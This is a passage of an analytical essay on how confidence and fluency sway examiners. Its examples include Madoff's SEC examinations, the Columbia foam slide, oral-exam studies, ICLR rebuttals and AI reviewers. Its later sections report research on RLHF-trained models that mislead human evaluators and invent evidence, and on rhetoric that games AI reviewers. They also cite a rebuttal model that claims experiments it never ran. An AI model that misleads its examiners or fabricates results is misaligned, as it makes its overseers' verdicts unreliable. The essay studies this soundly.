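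Madoff also controlled who spoke to the examiners. In sworn testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General, one of the 2005 examiners recalled dealing with him every day for two and a half to three months, sometimes for several hours at a time, and called him their "primary -- really exclusive" contact. The examiner found this odd because at most firms of that size they would have dealt with a compliance officer. Madoff's compliance officer was his brother Peter, whom the examiners met once or twice, so they had little chance to put the same question to two people and compare the answers.

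Madoff became furious when the examiners asked for documents he did not want to hand over. According to The Daily Beast's *Catch Me If You Can*, he repeatedly demanded to know what they were looking for and himself brought up front-running, which means using knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. This suspicion was convenient for him because he made no trades for his investment clients, so he could not be front-running on their behalf. He also dropped the names of senior SEC officials and said he was on the short list to be the agency's next chairman. A news report reposted as *I'm not sure whether to laugh or cry when I read this* adds that the examiners' superior discouraged them from pressing for the documents.

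However, Madoff's steering worked partly because the examiners were already focused on front-running, as he wanted. The examiner quoted above testified that others had set that focus before the examination began. Kotz also blames inexperienced teams, poor planning and a failure to communicate. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at once, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. His manner also cannot explain why staff ignored replies from outside institutions that pointed to an absence of trading.

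In the 2006 investigation, staff asked Madoff for his DTC account number. He later told the inspector general's office that he expected them to check it the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said, as quoted in the ABA Journal, but nobody called. On other occasions, staff drafted letters requesting trading data from the brokers' self-regulatory body and from his supposed trading partners in Europe, then decided not to send them. They said the self-regulatory body's data would take too long to review.

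Consultants repeated parts of the SEC's examinations of Madoff using trading data from outside his firm. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports their conclusion that such a comparison would probably have led examiners to the fictitious trades. Kotz found that several private firms, without such data or the power to compel answers, looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided not to invest. Their decision was easier because they could decline without proving anything.

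After Madoff passed the SEC's examinations, he told hesitant potential investors that the agency had already examined his operations. Kotz concluded that the examinations, which had missed the fraud, encouraged more people to give Madoff money.

### The warning at the bottom of a Columbia slide

An agenda can also steer examiners away from a flaw even when the authors aren't trying to hide it. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to assess the damage, and their managers, who had to decide whether to act, did nothing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

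In the terms used here, the engineers were the authors, their analysis of the damage was the artifact, and the managers were the examiners. The engineers relied on a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the engineers' slides on the results, with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people present information.

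The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily have taken this to mean that the real damage was likely to be less than predicted, but Tufte points out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage. At the very bottom, the engineers noted that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the model, Crater. They were applying Crater to something 640 times the size of anything used to calibrate it, though later analysis put the ratio at 400.

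The slide's layout and wording made the problem harder to see. It had six levels of headings and bullet points for only 11 short sentences. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, and Tufte argues that their meaning ranged from barely detectable to deadly. In a phrase about "it" being possible at sufficient mass and speed, "it" meant damage to the tiles.

More information disappeared as the analysis moved up the organization. The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes, even after they had shortened it to fit the schedule. The Mission Management Team, the group responsible for decisions during the flight, heard the analysis as a three-minute item. Recordings of the team's meetings show the leader hurrying to conclude that there was no threat to safety. E-mails in which other engineers described their worries never reached the team.

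NASA staff made three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account, as republished by Spaceflight Now. Managers refused the engineers' request and then expected them to show that there was a danger, which they could not do without the images. The Board calls this an inverted burden of proof because it thinks engineers should have to show that a flight is safe, not that it is unsafe.

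This is strong evidence against deliberate steering by the engineers, because people who want to conceal damage don't ask for photographs of it or put the most embarrassing number on a slide, even at the bottom. If anyone controlled the agenda, it was the managers, who limited the time and turned down the request. The Board does not describe them as trying to deceive anyone either. They had seen foam strike earlier flights without disaster and had come to regard it as routine.

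It is less clear how much the slide itself mattered. Tufte analyzed it after the accident, when everyone knew which line was important. We can't tell from his criticism what the managers would have done with a better slide, and they might have dismissed a clear warning too. The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. That view is a judgment about what probably happened rather than a finding about any particular manager.

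The Board suggests that a manager could have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The engineers could not have proved this with Crater alone, and the managers would have had a reason to get the images. Even a narrower question about how the foam compared with the objects in the tests would probably have brought out the ratio of 640 immediately, since the engineers had already written down both volumes. Madoff's examiners did ask him such questions, and he answered with more lies.

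## How far do fluency and confidence change the verdict?

An examiner can ask the right question and still give a weak answer too much credit because the author delivers it well. Rogers and Norton's listeners, who preferred a fluent evasion to a halting answer, were onlookers. Delivery also affects the verdicts of surgeons, teachers and scientific reviewers, who judge answers as part of their work.

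Much of the research comes from medicine, where oral examinations usually test what candidates know rather than work they have submitted. This research is therefore better evidence about how examiners mark answers than about how often unsound work passes.

### Actors in a surgery examination

Candidates who know more may also speak more easily, so a link between fluency and marks in an ordinary examination proves little. Burchard, Rowland-Morin and colleagues (1995), in *A surgery oral examination*, avoided this problem by having eight actors memorize transcripts of real oral examinations and filming them with the same examiner. The researchers varied the actors' verbal style, dress and gender, as well as the content of the answers. A group of 140 American and Canadian surgical raters scored the performances in 1990.

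Verbal style, dress and content affected the scores, and the researchers do not list gender as an influence. The raters' age, years in practice and experience as examiners did not significantly affect the scores they gave. The same four researchers had already found in 1991 that verbal style and dress influence scores, according to a review by Davis and Karunathilake (2005), *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems*.

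Two of the four later warned against overstating this. In a letter to a surgical journal, *Comparative Evaluation of Educational Methods in Surgical Resident Education*, Rowland-Morin and Coe (1995) wrote that their later and more comprehensive work had found that the content of an answer influenced the overall score most. They agreed with another surgeon that a poor answer deserves a failing grade. If content matters most, delivery probably decides mainly borderline cases.

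Agreement among the raters was 86% for good performances but only 67% for poor ones. Burchard and colleagues concluded that it takes more than one examiner to confirm a poor performance. The disagreement matters for false passes because a weak candidate seems more likely to get a lenient examiner than a strong candidate is to get a harsh one.

The raters watched recordings, so they couldn't ask questions. A real examiner who suspects that a confident answer is empty can ask a follow-up question, but one who is impressed by the answer may see no need to.

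Some of the same surgeons went on to teach delivery. Rowland-Morin, Coe and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of improving communication competency on the certifying examination*, describe a course they had offered since 1991 to candidates for the American Board of Surgery's examination. The course pointed out gaps in participants' knowledge but taught only verbal and nonverbal behavior. If such a course raises marks, some of the gain may come from performance alone, but some may be fair if clearer speech lets examiners see knowledge they would otherwise have missed.

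### Marking knowledge and manner together

Outside experiments, the same person usually judges both what a candidate knows and how well the candidate presents it. Houston and Myford's *Judges' perception of candidates' organization and communication* studied a medical specialty board's 2002 oral examination, in which 99 senior specialists rated 684 physicians on clinical competence and on organization and communication. The two sets of ratings were fairly closely related, and the competence ratings alone correctly predicted 80% of the organization and communication ratings.

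That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers correctly predicted 61.9% of the "acceptable" communication ratings and 88.3% of the "unacceptable" ones, which implies that roughly 70% of all ratings were "unacceptable". Someone who always guessed "unacceptable" would therefore have been right about that often.

Houston and Myford suggest that the link may come from a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects the judgment of another. A fluent candidate may seem more competent, or a competent one better organized. There may also have been no halo effect, since people who understand a case are likely to explain it in a sensible order.

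A separate written test gives some idea of whether speaking well reflects knowing the material. *Clinical communication skills compared with written and oral examination performance* covers 403 pharmacy students whose teachers marked their knowledge in an oral examination and rated their communication, including confidence, tone of voice, eye contact and pronunciation. Oral marks correlated at 0.49 with the communication ratings but only 0.19 with written examination marks. If speaking well had mainly reflected knowledge, written marks should also have risen with the communication ratings, but they hardly did.

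Still, 0.49 probably overstates how much the students' manner affected their marks. The teachers gave both the oral marks and the communication ratings, so a good answer may have made a student seem more confident. They also rated whether students were well prepared, which partly depends on knowledge. The written examination may have tested different material or skills.

### Personality and structured examinations

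Davis and Karunathilake cite three studies published between 1967 and 1992 in which oral marks correlated with candidates' scores on personality tests. They also cite research suggesting that candidates from ethnic minorities and candidates trained abroad faced hidden difficulties in the oral examination for British family doctors.

Some examiners think judging personality is part of the purpose of an oral exam. Davis and Karunathilake quote one who valued personal contact because it let examiners assess a candidate's manner, confidence and honesty, among other things. This may be reasonable when a profession is deciding whom to admit. When examiners are judging whether a thesis is correct, honesty is the only one of these three qualities that helps much, and they can easily mistake confidence for it.

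The usual remedy is a structured oral examination, in which examiners ask predetermined questions and mark the answers against a checklist. *Effectiveness of the Structured and Conventional Methods of Viva Examination* (Anbarasi, Karunakaran and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies of medical and dental students. Eight allowed a comparison of average marks, which differed by 0.46 between structured and conventional exams, well within what chance could produce. This comparison doesn't measure bias, because a format could favor fluent students over halting ones without changing the average.

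Structure seems to make examiners more consistent. In one of the reviewed studies, Puppalwar and colleagues examined 50 biochemistry students and found agreement between examiners of 0.876 in the structured format and 0.319 in the conventional one. *The structured oral examination as a method for assessing surgical residents* (Anastakis, Cohen and Reznick, 1991) found correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 between pairs of examiners. But two examiners can agree because the student's confident delivery impressed them both.

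Comparisons with other tests are more useful here. In another reviewed study, Gor and colleagues also gave 120 pathology students a multiple-choice test. Scores on it correlated at 0.52 with marks from the structured oral but at only 0.22 with marks from the conventional one. Anastakis and colleagues found similar correlations, from 0.48 to 0.51, between their structured oral and the residents' written and practical tests. These results would be expected if structure reduced the influence of manner, but also if it merely covered more of the syllabus or made marks depend less on which questions came up.

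Adding examiners also helps. Davis and Karunathilake cite a study in which reliability (the consistency of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.45 when one examiner took a candidate through four cases, 0.69 when each case had a different examiner, and 0.82 with eight cases and eight examiners. A larger panel averages out one examiner's preference for a particular accent or manner, but it can't remove a preference that all the examiners share.

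Structured questioning may also make it harder to expose a stock answer. Students and teachers in the studies that Anbarasi and colleagues reviewed liked having no cross-questions, which they considered fairer. But no standard list would have included the question that uncovered the faulty average in the river example.

### What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

When listeners have little else to go on, they tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. Psychologists call this the *confidence heuristic*. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that speakers who turn out to be wrong can lose more credibility if they were confident than if they were hesitant.

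*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness also made an error, saying a thief left an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. The uncertain witness who made the error was about as likely to produce a guilty verdict as the confident witness who made none, although with only about 12 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

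In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the hesitant one more credible. Because the mistakes were not about the accident, participants were apparently using them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general.

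MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by *calibration*, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. They propose that listeners assume confidence is a reasonable guide until they get evidence of a speaker's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers but children aged 5 and 6 did not, although the children did consider confidence and accuracy. Using calibration may therefore take more effort than reacting to a confident voice, and an examiner who is already thinking about the next question might not manage it.

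Suppose the river candidate insists that the annual average is completely reliable, then cannot defend the calculation. The examiner would have good reason to doubt the candidate's other confident answers, including the good one about the dry season. A candidate who admitted being unsure about the average would give the examiner less reason to doubt the other answers.

But the examiner has to find the mistake first. Madoff's confidence did him little harm while nobody checked his answers. An author who understands this could also try to fake calibration by conceding a few harmless points before bluffing about an important one.

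### Should universities mark fluency?

As British universities expanded oral assessment in 2026, some academics objected to marking schemes that reward delivery. Hurst, an associate dean at the University of York, cites wording such as "confident delivery" and "prompt and concise response". About 1% of adults stammer, and for them a long pause reflects a neurological difference in producing speech, not a gap in their knowledge. Giving these students 25% more time does not remove the block or the pressure of speaking live.

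Hurst opposes excusing these students from oral assessment because it would deprive them of practice and signal lower expectations. Hurst instead proposes taking delivery out of the marking criteria unless a course explicitly assesses public speaking, and offering alternatives such as a recorded talk followed by written questions. Hurst says removing phrases like "polished delivery" would cost nothing and remove the bias immediately.

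Leaving verbal polish out of the criteria may not stop it from affecting the verdict. Wright and Ji accept that leaving it out can be right, but point out that students still have to speak to show what they understand. Speaking skill then becomes a hidden part of the assessment. Some students arrive with years of practice in academic discussion, so an examiner who rewards confidence may be rewarding opportunities they had before university. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told Wright and Ji about departments that had introduced oral examinations without teaching students how to speak in them.

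These are arguments about fairness, and neither article measures how many marks students lose. The surgery experiments make a penalty plausible, though they varied verbal style in general and did not test stammering.

Confidence does carry some information about accuracy. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 people each tried to pick out faces they had seen from 16 lineups and reported how sure they were. Greater confidence predicted greater accuracy, even when people described their confidence in their own words. An examiner who ignored all signs of certainty would lose some of this information.

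However, those participants stated how sure they were, which is different from speaking smoothly. A student who stammers can still state a conclusion with complete certainty. The participants also had not rehearsed, unlike most people who defend a thesis.

Even when fluency is evidence of knowledge, it is a poor basis for a verdict. In an invented example, 100 students know their work and 100 do not. Fluent speakers make up 80 of those who know it and 50 of those who don't. A fluent student then has a 62% chance of knowing the work, compared with 29% for a halting one. An examiner who passed the fluent students and failed the rest would pass 50 who did not know their work and fail 20 who did. The figures would mislead the examiner even more about students who stammer, because their halting speech has nothing to do with what they know.

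When a student answers haltingly, it is better to ask another question. If the content of the answers is enough to decide the verdict, the examiner hardly needs to consider fluency.

### Authors' replies to human reviewers

Researchers defend their papers in writing, which removes voice, dress and eye contact but still allows confident wording. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, authors can answer their reviewers in a *rebuttal* before the final decision. ICLR publishes the exchanges, but when a reviewer changes a score, its website overwrites the original. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) had saved the original scores for 2024 and 2025, so their paper, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, could show which ones changed.

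In 2025, reviewers left 75% of 46,353 scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered 1%. In 2024, they left 81% unchanged and raised 17%. Some unchanged scores belong to reviews that authors never answered. Based on 2025 participation figures, scores rose in about 30% of the cases where authors replied.

These score changes mattered most to borderline papers, where the most common change was from 5 to 6 on a 10-point scale. When reviewers raised a score in 2025, it rose from 4.64 to 6.34 on average. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

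The strongest predictors of a score change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who had given low scores were more likely to raise them, especially if their colleagues had given higher ones. Many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had had little time to write a careful reply. Some changes that look like authors persuading reviewers are probably reviewers moving toward one another's scores.

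Kargaran and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the authors' replies in a sample of 4,000 papers. In their statistical model, clarifications backed by evidence had the strongest association with higher scores (coefficient 0.23), while vague or generic defenses were associated with unchanged scores (−0.29). This suggests that human reviewers respond more to evidence than to assurances.

The distinction is not clear-cut, though. Replies that merely agreed or disagreed had a coefficient of 0.19, close to the figure for evidence, and both estimates varied by about 0.1 between runs of the analysis. The researchers also stress that the results are correlational. Authors with sound papers probably have more evidence to offer, and reviewers might have come around to those papers anyway. Some authors run new experiments for their rebuttals. If those experiments improve the paper, a higher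 score is correct and has nothing to do with performance.

### How AI reviewers respond to wording

AI systems now review research too. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one AI review to the two human reviews of each submission in the first round for its 2026 meeting. If authors can raise their scores from such reviewers by changing only the wording, a high score is weaker evidence of sound work.

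In August 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published the largest test described here, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They took 120 anonymized ICLR submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and had two AI models rewrite them. Some versions made one aspect of the presentation more or less favorable, while others combined all the favorable changes. Including the originals, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI reviewers scored them under ordinary instructions and again under strict ones, producing 42,396 usable reviews.

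Most of the average effects were small. Versions with a single favorable change scored 0.16 points higher than the originals on a 10-point scale, and those with a single unfavorable change scored 0.14 lower. The framing of evidence and of novelty made the most difference. The chance that a reviewer would give at least a weak acceptance differed by 13 percentage points between favorable and unfavorable framings of the same evidence. Changes to vocabulary and sentence structure had almost no effect on average.

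Combining all the favorable changes worked well with one rewriting model and hardly at all with the other.

| AI reviewer | Average score, ordinary instructions | Average score, strict instructions | Change after combined rewrite by GPT-5.5 | Change after combined rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | 6.52 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | 4.75 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
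| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | 4.43 | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | 4.76 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | 4.21 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

The table's average scores are for manuscripts with a single change, and its last two columns come from reviews under ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores to GPT-5.5's supposedly improved versions than to the originals. The choice of reviewer affected scores far more than any of the rewrites did, since the most generous reviewer's average was 2.7 points above the harshest one's.

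Rewriting a paper more than twice added little. Papers that a model rewrote using feedback from an AI reviewer did slightly worse on average than papers it rewrote twice without feedback.

Low scores also tended to rise after rewriting and high scores to fall. With the combined rewrite, papers that an AI reviewer first scored from 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those scored from 8 to 10 lost 0.88. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. A paper that got a low score by chance would probably score higher the second time, even if nobody had changed it. In most cases, each AI reviewer scored each manuscript only once under each set of instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was noise.

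Cautious writing lost points, which is more worrying. On novelty and the scope of the claims, the cautious versions lost more than the bold versions gained. Wang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers penalized caution. Mock jurors in the witness experiments penalized confidence once they knew it was misplaced, but an AI reviewer that treats assertive wording as a sign of merit could penalize an honest author for being well calibrated.

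The framing of evidence and novelty also changed the reviewers' ratings of soundness and contribution more than their ratings of presentation. Wording may therefore still influence a reviewer's judgment of soundness even when soundness has its own score.

Telling the reviewers to ignore presentation did not help much either. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and ruled out rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between favorable and unfavorable versions did not shrink. It was 0.27 points under the ordinary instructions and 0.34 under the strict ones, with no consistent pattern across reviewers. Human examiners may respond differently to such instructions, but the result is a reason to doubt Hurst's hope that deleting a phrase from a marking scheme would remove the bias at once.

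Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the scientific content, and software checked citations, equations and code, but no check ensured that each sentence kept its meaning. Some of the score changes could therefore reflect small changes in what a paper claimed, not just in its wording.

### When authors contradict an AI reviewer

Unlike a paper, an author in an oral defense can argue back. Wang and colleagues found that AI reviewers tend to give way to confident rebuttals even when these contain no evidence. They also cite earlier work showing that people can talk AI models in general into agreement.

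Examiners are sometimes right to change their minds. A reviewer's first score may be too low, and an examiner who never changed an opinion would fail some sound work. But a reply without evidence gives the examiner almost nothing to judge by except the author's confidence. The human reviewers at ICLR mostly kept their scores when they received vague defenses. The comparison is rough, though, because nobody has given the same replies to both kinds of reviewer.

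If an AI examiner withdraws a correct objection under this kind of pressure, the author gets a false pass that may be hard to spot later. The transcript would show that the examiner raised the problem, the author replied, and the examiner accepted the reply.

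## What do AI authors learn when rewarded for convincing an examiner?

A human author who talks an examiner out of a correct objection gets one undeserved pass. For an AI system in training, that pass can also act as a reward that makes it more likely to argue the same way again.

### How a verdict changes a model

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model is an author defending its work, the reward could be the examiner's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

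A common version of the method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. In this invented group of four, the examiner passes whatever sounds convincing, so the average reward is 0.5:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 1 | +0.5 |
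| Wrong and convincing | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right and unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 |

Training encourages convincing wrong answers as much as convincing right ones, and it discourages right answers that the model explains badly. A model can therefore learn to give convincing wrong answers without intending to deceive anyone.

Most examiners catch some wrong answers, so right answers usually earn more reward on average. Training then favors both sound work and convincing defenses of wrong answers, and the outcome depends partly on which is easier to improve. Suppose a model solves half its problems, and the examiner passes all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 70%. If the model learns to solve 60% of the problems, the pass rate rises to 76%. If it instead learns to get 60% of its wrong answers past the examiner, the pass rate rises to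 80%, although it solves no more problems than before.

People are too slow and expensive to judge every attempt in a long training run. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model can pick up weaknesses in people's judgment and add mistakes of its own. People may notice at once that the answers are bad if an author exploits only the reward model's own mistakes, but they are less likely to notice if the author exploits weaknesses they share with the reward model.

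### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people without developers intending it. Most earlier experiments told models to deceive or trained them on deliberately flawed rewards.

The study used two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from human judgments of such arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem.

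Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of the programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

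The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

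Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

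The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. Evaluators put in no less effort on the trained model's answers, using the full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

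On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model did it better. To defend a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also contradicted itself less. In one case, the original model started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

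The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The programming model was never rewarded for explaining or arguing, but it learned to write programs that passed the kind of check a hurried examiner runs. An AI author could therefore learn to satisfy an examiner through the work it submits, before anyone asks a question.

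### What happened with a better reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed all the tests. People then judged a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. These models misled evaluators far less often than those trained on the imperfect rewards. This control is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem, since the training was otherwise similar.

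But the reading model trained this way did not explain its answers well. Its reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not encourage better arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An author trained like this might do sounder work and still fail an oral defense it should pass. Developers who want an author to be both right and able to show it probably need to reward explanations too, and then they again have to judge whether those explanations are good.

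The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the internal activity of the model trained with RLHF, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs. One possible reason for the difference is that the RLHF model had no internal sign of deception to find, because it had learned habits that happen to mislead people.

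The evaluators had little time, and even before RLHF they were wrong more than 40% of the time on the reading task, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. The models were also small and are now several years old. A specialist with a week and a modern testing tool might do much better, although a modern model might also mislead more skillfully. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' ability or let them question the model.

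*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other settings. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, all four measured kinds of misleading language became much more common. On questions meant to test political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with selected true statements) by 4.1%. This supports the idea that approval can rise while honesty falls, but a vague answer can still be correct, so it is weaker evidence about unsound work than a count of the wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

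### A model trained to answer reviewers

Replying to a peer reviewer is closer to an oral defense than submitting an answer for inspection is, because the reviewer has raised specific objections. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) trained a model called RebuttalAgent to write these replies. The paper treats a rebuttal as strategic persuasion in which the author has to guess what the reviewer knows and wants.

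RebuttalAgent first profiles the reviewer, estimating whether they lean toward acceptance, how skeptical they are, what their main worry is, and whether they are an expert on the topic. It also classifies the criticism, for example as a complaint about missing detail or a flawed evaluation. It then writes a strategy for the reply, and then the reply, using relevant passages from the paper. Human candidates do something similar when they read their examiners' publications before a viva.

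Training had two stages. First, the model imitated about 70,000 examples that stronger models had written from real reviews and author responses. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined four scores:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × response + 0.3 × diversity

RebuttalAgent learned to satisfy a copy of itself, taken after the first stage, that acted as a critic. This copy scored responses for persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence, so no reviewer's verdict entered the reward directly.

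He and colleagues added the diversity score because models trained without it fell back on numbered lists and stock phrases, which earned high marks but sounded mechanical. They print replies from two versions of the model to a reviewer who had asked whether an algorithm must restart when someone introduces new evidence. The version without the diversity score replied that it must, while the final version replied that this was unnecessary. The researchers present the second reply as more varied and human-sounding but don't comment on the contradiction, although an examiner would want to know which reply is true.

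Three experienced researchers compared replies to 100 criticisms without knowing which system had written them. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57 out of 10, against 8.50 for the model it started from and 9.26 for OpenAI's o3. It scored 9.34 for persuasiveness, up from 8.12. The other criteria were attitude, clarity and constructiveness, so none directly measured whether the reply was correct.

The ranking also depended on the judge. When GPT-5 scored a larger set of replies, o3 averaged 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83. He and colleagues mainly used a separate AI evaluator that they had trained to predict quality ratings, and they tried using that evaluator, or GPT-4.1, to supply the reward:

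| Source of the reward | Score from the AI evaluator | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.96 | 8.50 |
| A copy of the model (RebuttalAgent) | 9.42 | 9.57 |
| The AI evaluator | 9.45 | 8.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.35 | 9.59 |

The version trained to please the AI evaluator got that evaluator's highest score, slightly above RebuttalAgent's, but people liked it less than the other trained versions. The human comparison covered only 100 criticisms, so some of the gap may be chance.

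### Experiments that the model could not have run

He and colleagues removed criticisms from the training data if they called for new experiments, such as a comparison with another method. They say this prevents the model from inventing results.

One of their own examples suggests it doesn't. A reviewer had asked how a paper defined its "canonical space", a standard reference space for describing a moving object, and whether the choice affected performance. RebuttalAgent replied that "we have conducted additional experiments" and reported that one sampling method led to slightly faster convergence. It also said the revised paper described the details in "Section X.Y", an unfilled placeholder.

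RebuttalAgent can only write text, so it did not run these experiments. The paper's human authors may have done something similar, but the model normally sees only the review and passages from the paper. He and colleagues present the reply as an improvement because it identifies the reviewer's need for evidence and supplies it. If nobody ran the experiments, that evidence is fabricated where a reviewer would find it most persuasive.

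The filter probably failed because the reviewer's question didn't explicitly ask for an experiment. Many questions about a method are easier to answer by citing a new result. Removing direct requests for experiments leaves these questions in the training data, and a judge that rewards evidence without checking whether it exists would still encourage the model to invent some.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, built a similar system but took a different precaution. Its planner chooses between saying that the reviewer has misunderstood something and arguing that the criticism doesn't undermine the paper's main contribution. They left out admitting a weakness because language models already do that too readily, and left out promising new experiments because that could become an easy way to avoid answering.

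This makes sense if the paper is sound and the reviewer is mistaken. If the reviewer is right, the planner cannot choose to agree. In one example, a reviewer pointed out that a paper's method for hiding images did much worse than a rival at recovering the hidden image. The system proposed replying that the reviewer had used the wrong measure, that the method was better under certain conditions, or that it did well on a harder task. The last reply would be steering if the paper also claimed to do well on the original task. The system proposes these arguments without seeing the paper, then looks for the one that the paper best supports.

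Han and colleagues trained the planner on replies that had preceded a higher score from the reviewer. It learned to tell the human author's actual line of argument from five invented alternatives, choosing correctly 98.64% of the time. This result is less impressive because a version that wasn't given the paper still chose correctly 61.55% of the time, far above the 17% expected from guessing, so the real arguments must have differed noticeably from the invented ones.

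### Would these systems get weak papers accepted?

Neither study measured this. He and colleagues report ratings of individual replies but nothing about acceptance. Han and colleagues come somewhat closer because they use an AI judge trained to predict the score a reviewer would give after reading a reply. It matched the real reviewer's score exactly in 71% of test cases.

Across all papers, this judge's predicted score averaged 5.72 after human-written replies and between 5.68 and 5.88 after the system's replies, depending on which language model the system used. When GPT-4o compared pairs of replies, it preferred the system's to the human ones 51% to 76% of the time. The preferred replies did not always lead to higher predicted scores. With one of the models, GPT-4o preferred the system's reply 65% of the time, even though the predicted score was slightly lower than for the human replies.

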